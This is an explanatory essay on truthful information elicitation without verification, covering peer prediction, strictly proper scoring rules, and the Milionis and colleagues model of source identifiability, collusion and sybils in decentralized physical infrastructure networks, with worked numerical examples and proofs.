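# Source identifiability, collusion and sybil identities in truthful elicitation

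## Paying for information that nobody can check

Information elicitation without verification is the study of how to get honest reports from people when whoever asks the question will never see the right answer. Economists and computer scientists have worked on it since the early 2000s, mostly with product reviews, peer grading and data labelling in mind. They usually pay each person according to a formula that compares her report with other people's. In theory, these formulas can work well. They assume that nobody tampers with what the reviewers see, which is reasonable for reviews of products such as microwave ovens but less so for the following case.

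A customer pays a computing company extra for a server that the company says is in Frankfurt. The company might save money by running the server somewhere cheaper and faking its location, so its word alone is weak evidence, and nobody can go and look. The customer can have machines at known locations send the server a message and time the reply. A longer round trip suggests a greater distance. But the company can make the server look farther away than it is by delaying each reply a few milliseconds, though it has no comparable way to make it look nearer. The owners of the timing machines can also report any number they like.

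*Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) also uses location as its running example, and its names for the parties are convenient. The *source* is the party whose private information someone wants, here the company. An *observer* receives a signal about the source, here a round-trip time, and reports it. The *mechanism* is the rule for collecting the reports and turning them into payments. A blockchain program or a trusted third party could run it, and Milionis and colleagues assume that whoever runs it has no stake in the outcome.

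The order of moves matters. In a16z crypto's *Manipulated signals in DePIN protocols*, a plain-language account by the same authors, the source goes first and chooses how to distort the signals, within the limits that its true situation allows. The signals then arise, possibly with noise, and each observer sees only her own. Only after that does anyone report to the mechanism. (DePIN stands for decentralized physical infrastructure network: independent parties supply a physical service such as bandwidth, energy or sensor readings and earn payment for it, usually in tokens.)

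*Collusion* here means that the source and some of the observers coordinate their reports. A *sybil* is an extra identity that an existing participant creates. *Self-dealing* means that a source uses sybils to act as its own observer or customer.

### Why a tie is not enough

The problem would be much easier if the customer could learn the true location later. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 mechanisms in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and advises against using them wherever the truth is available, because payments based on the truth make honesty the best policy whatever anyone else says. When payments depend on other people's reports, a designer can usually only make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that it is each respondent's best choice if the others are honest too.

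A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. When the players hold private information and judge strategies by what they expect to earn, it is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is *strict* if any player who deviates alone ends up worse off.

A flat fee shows why the difference matters. If every observer gets a dollar per report regardless of its content, honesty is an equilibrium, since no lie earns more than a dollar. But lying and making numbers up are equilibria too. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) makes this point about a system with no payments, and *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes) makes it about a constant fee.

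If an observer expects the same payment for honest and false reports, almost any outside incentive can make lying more attractive. Inventing a server's response time takes less effort than measuring it, or the source might offer a one-cent bribe. In a strict equilibrium, the observer expects to earn more by reporting honestly, and the designer can widen that margin by multiplying every payment by the same factor. Miller and colleagues use one such factor both to compensate for effort and to outweigh a vendor's bribe or loyalty to a friend, up to whatever sum the designer decides to guard against. They acknowledge that a factor large enough to outweigh bribes may also induce more effort than the designer wants to pay for.

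Strictness is defined only for people who deviate alone, so it does not cover two observers who change their reports together, or an observer who coordinates with the source.

### Scoring a forecast

The margin comes from a scoring rule, which is used to pay forecasters. It scores a probability forecast against what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by stating the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

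Plausible rules fail this test. Say a forecaster thinks that rain has a 70% chance, and her pay is simply the probability she gave to whatever happened. Honesty earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. Announcing 100% earns 0.7, so she should exaggerate. The quadratic rule fixes this by charging for confidence. If q is the announced forecast and y is what happens, the rule pays

2q(y) − Σ q(z)²

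where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Now an announced 70% earns 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry, which is again 0.58 on average, while an announced 100% earns 1 or −1 and averages 0.4.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. If the forecaster believes p and announces q, her expected score is Σ p(z)² − Σ (p(z) − q(z))². Her announcement affects only the second term, the squared distance between her belief and her announcement, which is zero only when she announces her true belief.

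The logarithmic rule, another common choice, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but its penalties have no limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens owes an infinite amount.

### Putting a peer in place of the truth

A weather forecaster can be paid once the weather is known, but the server never observes an outcome against which to score a report. Miller and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2005) used another rater's report in place of the outcome, and called this the peer-prediction method. Each rater reports only what she saw. The centre, their word for whoever runs the mechanism, works out what that signal implies about another rater's likely report, treats the result as a forecast, and scores it against what the other rater reports. If the other rater is honest, a false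 report commits the first rater to a forecast she does not believe, which lowers her expected payment under a strictly proper scoring rule. The same reasoning applies to every rater, so honest reporting by all of them is a strict equilibrium.

This works only under *stochastic relevance*, which means that different signals must lead an observer to different beliefs about what the others saw. Miller and colleagues show that when raters are looking at the same product, the condition fails only by numerical coincidence. When it does fail, honesty loses its advantage. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in economic theory that reports a rejected attempt to elicit honest grades this way, notes that if the scoring statistic is independent of the agent's own signal, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one.

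Simply paying people to agree would be easier to explain, but it rewards false reports when one answer is much more common than the other. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and 85% of the buyers of a good one have a good experience, as do 45% of the buyers of a bad one. A buyer with a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer had a good one. If she is paid only for agreeing with the next buyer, she should say "good". Under the logarithmic rule, she loses 0.69 on average by honestly saying "bad" and 0.75 by falsely saying "good", because the rule treats "good" as a 71% forecast, which she considers too high.

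These payments require the centre to know how common good products are and how often experiences mislead, and the raters must share those beliefs. Under Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, the centre no longer needs to know the prior beliefs. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts other people's answers, and the centre scores both. As Witkowski and Parkes note, the respondents must still have the same prior beliefs, and there must be enough respondents. Milionis and colleagues base their payment rule on a later mechanism of Prelec's from the same family.

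### The method in numbers

Two observers test a server's connection, which is good or poor with equal probability. Each test gives the right answer ("high" for good, "low" for poor) with probability 0.8, and the tests err independently. For the moment, the source does nothing.

An observer who reads "high" concludes that the connection is good with probability 0.8. Her peer's test then reads "high" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she reads "low", the same calculation gives a probability of 0.68 that her peer also reads "low" and 0.32 that he reads "high". The two readings imply different forecasts, so stochastic relevance holds. In both cases, the squared probabilities add up to 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.5648. The quadratic rule pays 2 × 0.68 − 0.5648 = 0.7952 when the two reports match and 2 × 0.32 − 0.5648 = 0.0752 when they differ.

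An honest observer paired with an honest peer matches 68% of the time and earns 0.5648 on average, while a lone liar matches 32% of the time and earns 0.3056. The table gives the average earnings for these and some other combinations.

| The peer | Observer reports her reading | Observer reports the opposite | Observer always says "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports her reading | 0.5648 | 0.3056 | 0.4352 |
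| always says "high" | 0.4352 | 0.4352 | 0.7952 |
| reports the opposite | 0.3056 | 0.5648 | 0.4352 |

If her peer is honest, an observer scores highest by being honest too. Skipping the test and always reporting "high" earns her 0.4352 points, which is 0.1296 less than she would earn by running the test and reporting honestly. If a test costs her ten cents, the designer has to pay more than about 77 cents per point to make running it worthwhile.

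The margin between honesty and a lone lie depends heavily on how accurate the tests are. If the tests are right with probability r, the margin is 2(2r − 1)⁴, which is 0.2592 at r = 0.8 and 0.0002 at r = 0.55. Stochastic relevance still holds at r = 0.55, but the designer would have to multiply the payments by about 1,300 to give the same incentive as at r = 0.8.

In the row where the peer always says "high", the best reply is to always say "high" as well. Each observer then earns 0.7952, the most the rule ever pays, without anyone having run a test. An observer who says "low" instead gets 0.0752. Always saying "high" is therefore also a strict equilibrium, and the 0.72 lost by deviating is nearly three times the margin that protects honesty. Universal lying is another equilibrium, and the bottom row shows that it pays exactly as much as universal honesty. The theorem of Miller and colleagues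 is correct, but it shows only that observers have no reason to stop being honest when everyone else is honest. The payments don't lead observers to become honest if they are all following one of the other equilibria.

Observers can all end up giving the same report, as in the always-"high" outcome, without conspiring. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows how this can happen when observers see a fine-grained number, must report it as "high" or "low", and are paid for plain agreement. The rule above amounts to paying for agreement because it is symmetric. In the paper's main example, each number is the sum of a shared part and a private error, both standard normal, and the designer asks for "high" above 0.1. An observer who sees 0.11 should say "high", but she gives only a 48% chance that her peer's number also exceeds 0.1, so "low" pays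 better. Once observers just above the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13. Observers just above that then have the same reason to switch, and the threshold keeps rising until everyone says "low" about everything. In the paper's analysis, mechanisms that compare reports across many questions and deduct for agreement that would have occurred anyway hold up better, though often at a single threshold that the designer does not get to pick.

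Field experience does not settle how much of this matters. Lehmann judges the evidence that such mechanisms improve honesty to be sparse and weak, and blames their complexity, since payment gives no incentive to respondents who cannot see how their reports affect it. In one of the more encouraging trials in the review, Karger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Participants who were paid for matching a reference group did better than those who were simply asked. However, the reference group consisted of proven expert forecasters, whom participants may well have taken as a stand-in for the truth, so the trial is not a clean test of strangers checking each other's reports.

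The theory also assumes that people try to maximize their average score, with each extra point worth the same to them. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the guarantee fails when people are paid a bonus for clearing a cutoff, a common way to pay online workers. To account for people who dislike risk, Miller and colleagues had already suggested paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Zhang and colleagues show that this works for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, though it makes the scores noisier.

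### A source that interferes

Now suppose the source, a company with a poor connection, can recognise test traffic and give it priority, so that each test reads "high" with probability 0.8, as if the connection were good. Observers who don't know this keep reporting honestly and earn the same as before, but the designer wrongly concludes that the connection is good. Observers who do know have a reason to lie. Every connection now tests as good, so a "low" reading is due to chance, and the probability that a peer's test reads "high" is still 0.8. If the peer reports honestly, an observer who reads "low" earns 0.2192 on average by reporting "low" and 0.6512 by reporting "high".

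Miller and colleagues came close to addressing this problem. In a footnote on rating sellers rather than products, they warn that a seller who strategically varies the quality of service might break the correlation between successive raters' experiences, which the scoring depends on. They also discuss collusion among raters, and suggest choosing each rater's counterpart at random after the reports are in. But in their model, the product's quality is fixed and nobody deliberately causes the raters' errors.

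According to Milionis and colleagues, the literature that followed had not considered a source that manipulates the signals before the observers report them. They mention a setting where this could matter, a 2022 study in which Hussam, Rigol and Roth used peer prediction to learn from neighbours which small entrepreneurs were most able. An entrepreneur who expected this might first work to impress the neighbours. Job references raise the same problem, since an applicant can mislead her referees long before anyone asks them for a letter.

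Standard peer prediction also assumes that the observers are different people. If both observers in the example are one person under two names, that person earns 1.5904 a round by saying "high" twice, without doing any test. If that person is also the source, the customer is paying the company to vouch for itself.

Milionis and colleagues posed the problem in this form in a manuscript dated 3 February 2025, revised it that March, and published a later version at the Financial Cryptography conference in 2026. They describe it as the first formal model of eliciting unverifiable information from a source through signals that others receive. Their immediate motive was decentralized physical infrastructure networks (DePINs). Existing networks, they write, had either assumed truthful reports or left disputes to governance and audits, while academic work on them had capped the share of malicious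 participants and assumed the rest were honest. They find that payments can make truthful reporting strictly best if and only if the source is identifiable, meaning roughly that it can never produce the same pattern of signals from two different true situations. They also find that payments generally offer no protection against collusion between the source and its observers.

All five authors had ties to a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tim Roughgarden heads its research and Scott Kominers is a research partner. Joseph Bonneau held a position there during part of the work, and Jason Milionis and Jens Ernstberger did some of their work as interns there. Unlike the March 2025 version, the 2026 version discloses that a16z crypto invests in DePIN protocols and reviewed a draft for compliance. Both versions say that the opinions are the authors'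 own. Anyone can check the proofs, and the collusion result does little to promote networks that let anybody join. The financial interest is more relevant to the framing, such as the remark that these networks are among the largest and most natural applications of peer prediction, for which the authors give no figures.

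## What identifiability requires, and why truth cannot be made strictly best without it

Whether payments can make honesty strictly best depends on what the source can do to the signals, so Milionis and colleagues begin by listing its possible actions.

Nature first draws the source's true information, x, and any relevant facts about the observers, such as their locations, from a probability distribution that everyone knows. The source learns x and picks a joint probability distribution, D, for the observers' signals. Nature then draws one signal for each observer from D. Finally, the observers report their signals, and the source reports a value of x and a distribution. Any of these reports may be false, and the mechanism receives only the reports, not x, D or the signals themselves.

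The source cannot pick just any D. Each value of x has a *feasible set*, written L_x. It contains all the joint distributions that a source with true information x can bring about and that count as consistent with x. The source may pick a distribution from L_x, or one that belongs to no value's feasible set at all. In symbols, D must lie in

L_x ∪ {D′ : D′ ∉ L_x′ for every x′}

This rules out distributions that are feasible only for some other value. All players know the whole collection of feasible sets, which Milionis and colleagues call the model specification.

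In practice, that restriction means that if the owner of a poor server can make it test exactly like a good one, the designer must also put the good server's distribution in the poor server's set. Leaving it out would assume that such cheating is impossible. The model is less restrictive about distributions that fit no value. Taken literally, it allows a poor server to pass every test, provided that no kind of server is supposed to do so. But anyone who recognises that a pattern fits no value can detect the interference.

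Milionis and colleagues advise designers to draw each L_x as narrowly as they realistically can, since narrow sets are less likely to overlap, while leaving the source as free as possible to misreport. If a designer draws the sets too narrowly by overlooking something the source can do, the resulting theorem will be valid but will not apply to that source.

### When feasible sets overlap

A source is *identifiable* if, for any two different values x₁ and x₂, the sets L_x₁ and L_x₂ have no distribution in common.

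Suppose a server's connection is either good or poor. Each observer tests it once, independently of the others, and it passes with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor. If nobody can interfere, the feasible sets L_good and L_poor each contain one distribution, with pass rates 0.9 and 0.5, so the source is identifiable. Suppose instead that the owner of a good connection can slow it down. If she can lower the pass rate as far as 0.5, L_good covers every rate from 0.5 to 0.9, which includes the only rate in L_poor, so the source is not identifiable. If she can lower it only to 0.7, L_good covers 0.7 to 0.9, the sets do not overlap, and the source is identifiable.

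The two sets must have no distribution in common. The range from 0.5 to 0.9 and the set containing only 0.5 are different, but they share 0.5, so they fail the condition. The definition also does not depend on motive. Owners seldom want a good connection to look poor, and a later section covers the weaker guarantee available when distortion runs only one way. The earlier example of a company that gives test traffic priority is more worrying, because there a poor connection could produce the test results of a good one.

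Because the sets contain joint distributions, observers can sometimes tell two sources apart by combining their observations, even when none of them could do so alone. Suppose one server fails each test independently half the time, another is completely offline half the time, and two observers run their tests at the same moment. Each observer sees a 50% pass rate with either server, so a designer who looked at the pass rates separately could not tell the servers apart. But both tests pass 25% of the time with the unreliable server and 50% of the time with the one that goes offline.

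### Unlimited data and a single draw

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if anyone who knew the exact distribution of the data could work out the parameter's value. Unlimited data would reveal that distribution. Milionis and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense. Someone who knew the feasible sets and had unlimited draws from D could determine the only x that fits.

The mechanism, however, gets only one draw. This can be enough because the source states x, so the mechanism does not have to work it out. The payments only have to make a true statement worth more on average than a false one. Take the server whose pass rate cannot fall below 0.7 if it is good, and suppose for now that an observer reports one test honestly. An owner who says "good" receives $1.00 if the server passes and pays $1.50 if it fails. An owner who says "poor" gets nothing. Saying "good" is worth 75 cents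 on average at a pass rate of 0.9, 25 cents at 0.7 and minus 25 cents at 0.5. Both kinds of owner do strictly better by telling the truth, even though one test is weak evidence of which kind of server it is.

Milionis and colleagues stress that their definition rules out only identical distributions and allows feasible sets to come arbitrarily close. A good server that could fall to 0.501 would still be identifiable. The designer could still write a suitable bet, but it would need much larger sums or many more tests.

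Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*, work out how many observations are needed in a closely related problem. An agent is either good or bad and draws samples from a distribution that depends on its type. It can turn each sample into any of the signals permitted for that sample, and it wants to be accepted whether it is good or bad. Their running example is a hiring committee that looks only at where researchers have published. A researcher has ideas of various kinds (the samples) and chooses where to publish each one (the signals), though not every venue takes every kind of idea.

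They use total variation distance to measure how far the good agent can keep its distribution of signals from anything the bad agent can produce in response. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the resulting distance, ε, is zero, no acceptance policy works, however many signals it uses, because the bad agent can reproduce the good agent's behaviour signal by signal, even if the good agent adjusts to what it has already sent.

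If ε is positive, a simple policy works. The designer finds the group of signals that a good agent can send more often than a bad one by the widest margin, measures the share of the agent's signals that fall in this group, and accepts if that share exceeds a cutoff halfway between the highest shares the two types can achieve. With 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² signals, the chance of rejecting a good agent and the chance of accepting a bad one are both at most δ. The dependence on 1/ε² is unavoidable because, in the simplest case, the problem amounts to telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε, which is known to take a number of tosses proportional to 1/ε².

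The table applies the formula to the server, with δ at 5%. The last column assumes the source is paid on a single test. If the source claims "good", its payments for a pass and for a fail must differ by at least the amount shown there to outweigh an outside gain of one dollar from lying in either direction.

| Lowest pass rate of a good server | Gap above a poor server's 0.5 | Tests sufficient for 5% errors | Difference in payment between pass and fail |
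|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 38 | $5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 150 | $10 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 2,397 | $40 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 59,915 | $200 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | about 6 million | $2,000 |

The formula overestimates how many tests are needed, and at a gap of 0.2 fewer than half of the 150 would be enough. Still, halving the gap quadruples the number of tests and doubles the stakes. The designer can use more tests to lower the stakes by basing the payment on the total from many tests. When the gap is small, using four times as many tests roughly halves the stakes.

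With ten kinds of bad agent instead of one, the general policy of Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer needs more than ten times as many signals, because a good agent may have to distinguish herself from each kind in a different way. In their example, a strong applied researcher can show that she is not a theorist by publishing at an applied conference. To show that she is not a weaker applied researcher, she may need to publish at a theory conference, and she cannot send the same paper to both.

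Large stakes also cost honest participants money. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026) builds on the model of Milionis and colleagues to study networks that confiscate part of a provider's deposit when it fails an audit. To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the detection gap, the amount by which cheating raises the chance of failing. Qazi calls the largest such quotient, across all ways and circumstances of cheating, the deterrence ratio.

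Suppose cheating saves a provider $10 and honest providers fail 5% of audits by bad luck. If cheats fail 25% of the time, a $50 penalty is enough to deter cheating, and it costs an honest provider $2.50 per audit on average. If cheats fail 6% of the time, the penalty has to be $1,000, which costs an honest provider an average of $50 per audit, and the network must pay her that much more to keep her. If cheats fail no more often than honest providers, no penalty is large enough. In Qazi's model, the threat of lower future pay can replace part of the deposit, but the two together must still reach the deterrence ratio.

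Qazi's result is about networks that reduce each audit to a pass or a fail, and this step can lose information. A network could distinguish the unreliable server from the one that goes offline by using the two observers' reports together, but not by using only one observer's result.

Milionis and colleagues consider only signals with discrete values, such as pass and fail. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, extend the idea to readings on a continuous scale. Their example is a landowner who earns credits for carbon stored in soil. Drying the site before the measurement makes most of the prediction models they tested overestimate the carbon. In their set-up, each reading is the true carbon level, plus the amount of drying multiplied by that model's sensitivity to drying, plus random error. If all the sensitivities are equal,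 drying affects the readings exactly as extra carbon would. A payment rule based on the reports alone can then deter drying only if it sometimes pays honest owners less for having more carbon.

If the sensitivities differ, two readings are enough in principle, since they give two equations for two unknowns. But solving the equations magnifies the measurement errors. With sensitivities of 1 and 2 and equally large, independent errors, the typical error in the carbon estimate is 2.2 times that of a single reading. With sensitivities of 1 and 1.1, it is about 15 times. Song and colleagues tried their method on 37,280 European soil spectra with eight prediction models and a modelled drying effect. Methods that ignored the drying gave up to 57% too much credit. Their method was nearly unbiased, but it made larger errors when the owner was honest and had only modest power to detect drying. The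 researchers also had no samples measured both wet and dry to check it against.

### The proof of impossibility

If the gap disappears, larger payments and more tests no longer help. Milionis and colleagues prove that no mechanism can make honest reporting a strict equilibrium when the source is not identifiable.

They argue by contradiction. If the source is not identifiable, there are two different values, x₁ and x₂, whose feasible sets share some distribution D. Suppose that a mechanism nevertheless makes honesty a strict equilibrium. Let the observers report honestly, and let u be the source's payment. Once the source has chosen D, it can report x₁ or x₂, and these reports earn on average

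A = E[u((x₁, D), y)] and B = E[u((x₂, D), y)]

where the signals y come from D in both cases.

A source faces the same A and the same B whether its true value of x is x₁ or x₂. The payment depends on what people report, and x can affect the observers' reports only through the signals. The source has chosen D, and signals drawn from D are the same in both cases.

For truth to be strictly best, reporting x₁ must earn more when the truth is x₁, so A > B, and reporting x₂ must earn more when the truth is x₂, so B > A. These inequalities cannot both hold, so no such mechanism exists.

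The same thing happens with the bet on the server. At a pass rate of 0.5, saying "good" loses 25 cents on average and saying "poor" earns nothing. The owner of a poor server therefore says "poor", but so does the owner of a good server who has slowed it to 0.5. If the designer raises the payments until "good" is worth more at that rate, both owners say "good". If she makes the two answers worth exactly the same, neither owner loses by being honest, but, as with a flat fee, a one-cent bribe would be enough to make lying pay more.

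The proof holds even if the designer knows all the feasible sets and uses them in her formula. Multiplying the payments doesn't help, because it multiplies A and B by the same factor. Repeating the process doesn't help if the source chooses D every time. Cleverer questions don't help either, because a source with one true value can give whatever answers it would have given with the other. More observers help only if their signals respond differently to the two values, so that the source can no longer produce the same joint distribution from both.

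However, this argument assumes that the source cares only about the payment. It would fail if a company that calls its connection good must then carry heavy traffic, and doing so costs more on a poor connection. Companies with good and poor connections would then value the same claim differently, so a contract that holds them to their claims might separate them when tests cannot.

### Earlier conditions and impossibility results

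Economists had already used the name "identifiability" for a different condition. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, consider several people whose private information is statistically related. The designer can compare their reports and fine anyone whose report looks wrong, but she can't add or keep any money, so each fine must go to the other participants. One of them might then lie to make someone else look like a liar and collect the fine.

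Kosenok and Severinov's condition requires that whenever the reports as a whole depart from the pattern honesty would produce, at least one person, given what she reported, could not have caused the departure by lying on her own. The designer can safely pay that person. A further condition, due to Crémer and McLean, ensures that nobody can lie without disturbing the pattern. Kosenok and Severinov prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient to guarantee efficient decisions, a balanced budget and voluntary participation whatever people's preferences are.

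So Kosenok and Severinov's condition helps a designer clear someone of lying, while source identifiability concerns whether the signals can reveal what is true. Their condition also fails less easily. With three or more people, none of whom has far more possible types than the others, it fails only by numerical coincidence, because the people don't choose how their information is related. But a source that shapes its own signals can create an overlap deliberately, and a small change in the numbers will not remove it. For example, if a good server can lower its rate to anything between 0.5 and 0.9, it can match a poor server at 0.51 as easily as one at 0.5.

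Waggoner and Chen (2013) proved in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that a payment formula cannot make truth strictly best if it does not depend on who knows what and must work whatever the respondents know. This holds even when respondents cannot tamper with anyone's signals. Suppose an expert can distinguish situations that look identical to everyone else. The others behave the same way in all of these situations, so an answer that is best for the expert in one is best in all of them, and she has no strict incentive to reveal which one she sees.

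This is compatible with the payment rule of Milionis and colleagues, which also works without knowing the feasible sets, because their rule guarantees honesty only if the source is identifiable and each observer's signal carries information about the others' signals. Waggoner and Chen require success in every case, including that of the lone expert. They also prove that if each respondent has only finitely many possible reports, there is always an equilibrium in which the reports reveal nothing.

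*Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) shows that stochastic relevance is necessary for making truth strictly best, even when the designer knows exactly how everyone's signals are related. Suppose two of an observer's possible signals leave her with the same beliefs about what everyone else saw. Any given report then earns her the same on average after either signal, so she loses nothing by reporting one when she has seen the other. The paper also shows that stochastic relevance is sufficient for eliciting signals, by extending the peer-prediction method so that each report is scored against all the others together.

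Milionis and colleagues credit the general ideas of both papers for their proof, and the link with Zhang and Chen is especially close. A source that has chosen D knows both x and D, but D alone determines what it should expect the observers to report. The source therefore has the same beliefs about the observers whether its true value is x₁ or x₂, like the observer whose two signals lead to the same beliefs. Source identifiability is, in effect, stochastic relevance applied to the source across all the distributions it might have chosen.

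### A source that chooses its own signals

The comparison with an observer is imperfect, because an observer doesn't choose her signal, while the source chooses D and may never want to choose a distribution that fits two values. The proof still requires truth to be strictly best after the source has chosen such a distribution. Milionis and colleagues do something similar in their positive result, where they take the source's choice of D as given when they judge strictness.

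A designer could instead compare whole plans, each consisting of a distribution and a report. In the earlier example, which is not identifiable, the owner of a good server can slow it to a pass rate of 0.5. Suppose an owner who says "good" receives $1.50 for a pass and pays $3.50 for a fail, while "poor" again earns nothing. (This leaves aside pass rates that fit neither kind of server.) An owner who leaves a good server alone and says "good" earns $1.00 on average, more than under any other plan open to her. The owner of a poor server would lose $1.00 on average by saying "good", so she says "poor". Each owner therefore strictly prefers an honest plan, although the feasible sets overlap. An owner would do better by lying only if she had already slowed a good server to a pass rate below 0.7, which she has no reason to do.

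Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer allow for this by measuring distance in one direction at a time. In the server example, the distance from good to poor is 0.4, while the distance from poor to good is zero, because a good server can copy a poor one. The designer needs only the distance from good to poor, because she announces her policy in advance and a good agent that wants to be accepted chooses signals that a bad agent cannot match.

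In their hiring example, NeurIPS is a conference that takes all kinds of ideas. A strong applied researcher who sends everything there looks exactly like a strong theorist who does the same, so she is not identifiable in the sense of Milionis and colleagues. The committee can still pick her out by counting papers at KDD, an applied conference, because 90% of her ideas would suit it, compared with 60% of the theorist's. But the weaker requirement is harder to check. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether the one-way distance is positive is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for large cases. In the same model, checking whether two feasible sets overlap takes only a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

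The stricter standard makes sense if a good source might end up with ambiguous signals for reasons unrelated to the payments. For example, a company might throttle a fast connection to save money, while the designer still wants to know how fast it can run.

Comparing whole plans is also less useful when the poor source has more options. A company with a poor connection that gives test traffic priority can do and say everything that a company with a good connection can, so it can earn at least as much. It will strictly prefer to admit that its connection is poor only if the admission pays more than a company with a good connection earns by reporting honestly. A designer could arrange this by rewarding bad test results from companies that admit to poor connections, but few customers would want to pay for honesty that way. If the two feasible sets are identical, both kinds of company can choose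 the same plans for the same expected payments, so no mechanism can make honesty strictly best for both.

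## A payment rule that makes truth strictly best when the source is identifiable

The bet on the server worked because the designer knew what pass rates to expect from good and poor connections. The *cross-checking mechanism*, Milionis and colleagues' payment rule, uses the same formula for every application. It makes honest reporting a strict equilibrium when source identifiability and stochastic relevance hold.

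Once the source has chosen D and the observers have seen their signals, the reports come in four steps:

1. Each observer reports her signal.
2. The source announces a value of x and a distribution, both to the mechanism and to the observers.
3. Each observer looks up which value's feasible set contains the announced distribution and names that value, or says that there is none. She also declares a number, π, which should be the probability that the announced distribution gave to her own signal.
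4. The mechanism pairs the observers at random, and each of them forecasts her partner's signal.

The observers commit to their signals before they hear the source, so the announcement can't influence those reports. A footnote describes a lighter version of the last step, in which an observer gives the probability of only one randomly chosen signal.

### What each payment is for

Call two paired observers i and j. Let y_i be the signal that i reports, π_i the probability she declares for it, and q_i(y_j) the probability that she forecast for the signal j reported. With natural logarithms, i receives

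log(q_i(y_j)/π_j) − | log(q_j(y_i)/π_i) − log(q_i(y_j)/π_j) |

plus 1 if all the observers name the same value of x.

The log ratio at the front compares the probability i gave her partner's signal after seeing her own with that signal's prior probability. It is positive if seeing her own signal raised the probability she gave to what her partner then reported. This term rewards a good forecast, but it doesn't depend on the signal she reports, so on its own it would give her no reason to report that signal truthfully.

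The mismatch term, between the vertical bars, deducts any difference between i's log ratio about j and j's log ratio about i. If both observers are honest, the two ratios are equal because association is symmetric. For example, if dark clouds double the probability of rain, then rain doubles the probability that there were dark clouds. An observer who reports one signal and forecasts from another breaks this equality, which lowers their payment.

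The source receives P(D, y), where P is any strictly proper scoring rule, D is the announced distribution and y is the full set of reported signals. It also receives a bonus of 1 if every observer names the same value of x as it does. The scoring rule gives the source a reason to announce the true distribution, and the bonus gives it a reason to attach the right value of x. The observers name x by looking up the announced distribution, not by judging from their own measurements, so evidence against a lying source can come only through the scoring rule.

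### Two observers and a shared disturbance

Suppose two observers test a server at the same moment, and congestion that the source can't foresee affects both tests. Under the true distribution, both read "high" with probability 0.34, both read "low" with probability 0.34, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.16. Each observer reads "high" half the time, and the readings match 68% of the time.

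An honest observer's log ratio is log(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 when the two reports match and log(0.32/0.5) = −0.446 when they differ. The mismatch term is zero in both cases. The table shows the expected payment, excluding the bonus, for an observer who read "high" and has an honest partner.

| What she does | Partner reports "high" | Partner reports "low" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and forecasts honestly | 0.307 | −0.446 | 0.066 |
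| Reports "low", forecasts honestly | −0.446 | −1.200 | −0.688 |
| Reports "low", forecasts as if she had read "low" | −0.446 | 0.307 | −0.205 |

The consistent lie in the last row avoids the mismatch penalty, but it commits her to a forecast she doesn't believe.

The average of 0.066 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It equals Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)), where p is the observer's forecast after seeing her signal and q is what she would have forecast without it. The log ratio is the logarithmic score of her updated forecast minus the score of the old one. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, she expects the updated forecast to score at least as well, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only if her signal didn't change her forecast.

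Milionis and colleagues use this to show that honest observers have no reason to refuse to take part. That holds on average, but a single payment can be negative. If an observer assigns 5% to a signal whose prior probability was 50%, and her partner then reports that signal, she gets −2.3, or −1.3 with the bonus. A network would need a deposit from her to collect what she owes.

The source's score may also need an added constant to keep every payment from falling below zero. The paper adds ½ to the quadratic rule, which is enough if the rule is q(y) − ½ Σ q(z)². The version given earlier is twice as large and can fall to −1, so it needs a constant of 1.

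### Why honesty is a strict equilibrium

If the source has chosen a distribution D from L_x and the observers are honest, their reports follow D, so announcing anything other than D lowers the source's expected score. Because the source is identifiable, D belongs to no other value's feasible set, so the observers all name x, and the source collects the bonus only if it names x too. An honest source therefore maximizes both its expected score and its bonus, and any other announcement lowers its expected reward.

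Suppose everyone except one observer is honest. She has to name x to keep the bonus. She can't affect π_j, so the log ratio acts as a logarithmic score for her forecast, and only her true belief maximises it. The mismatch term can only reduce her pay, and it is zero if she is honest.

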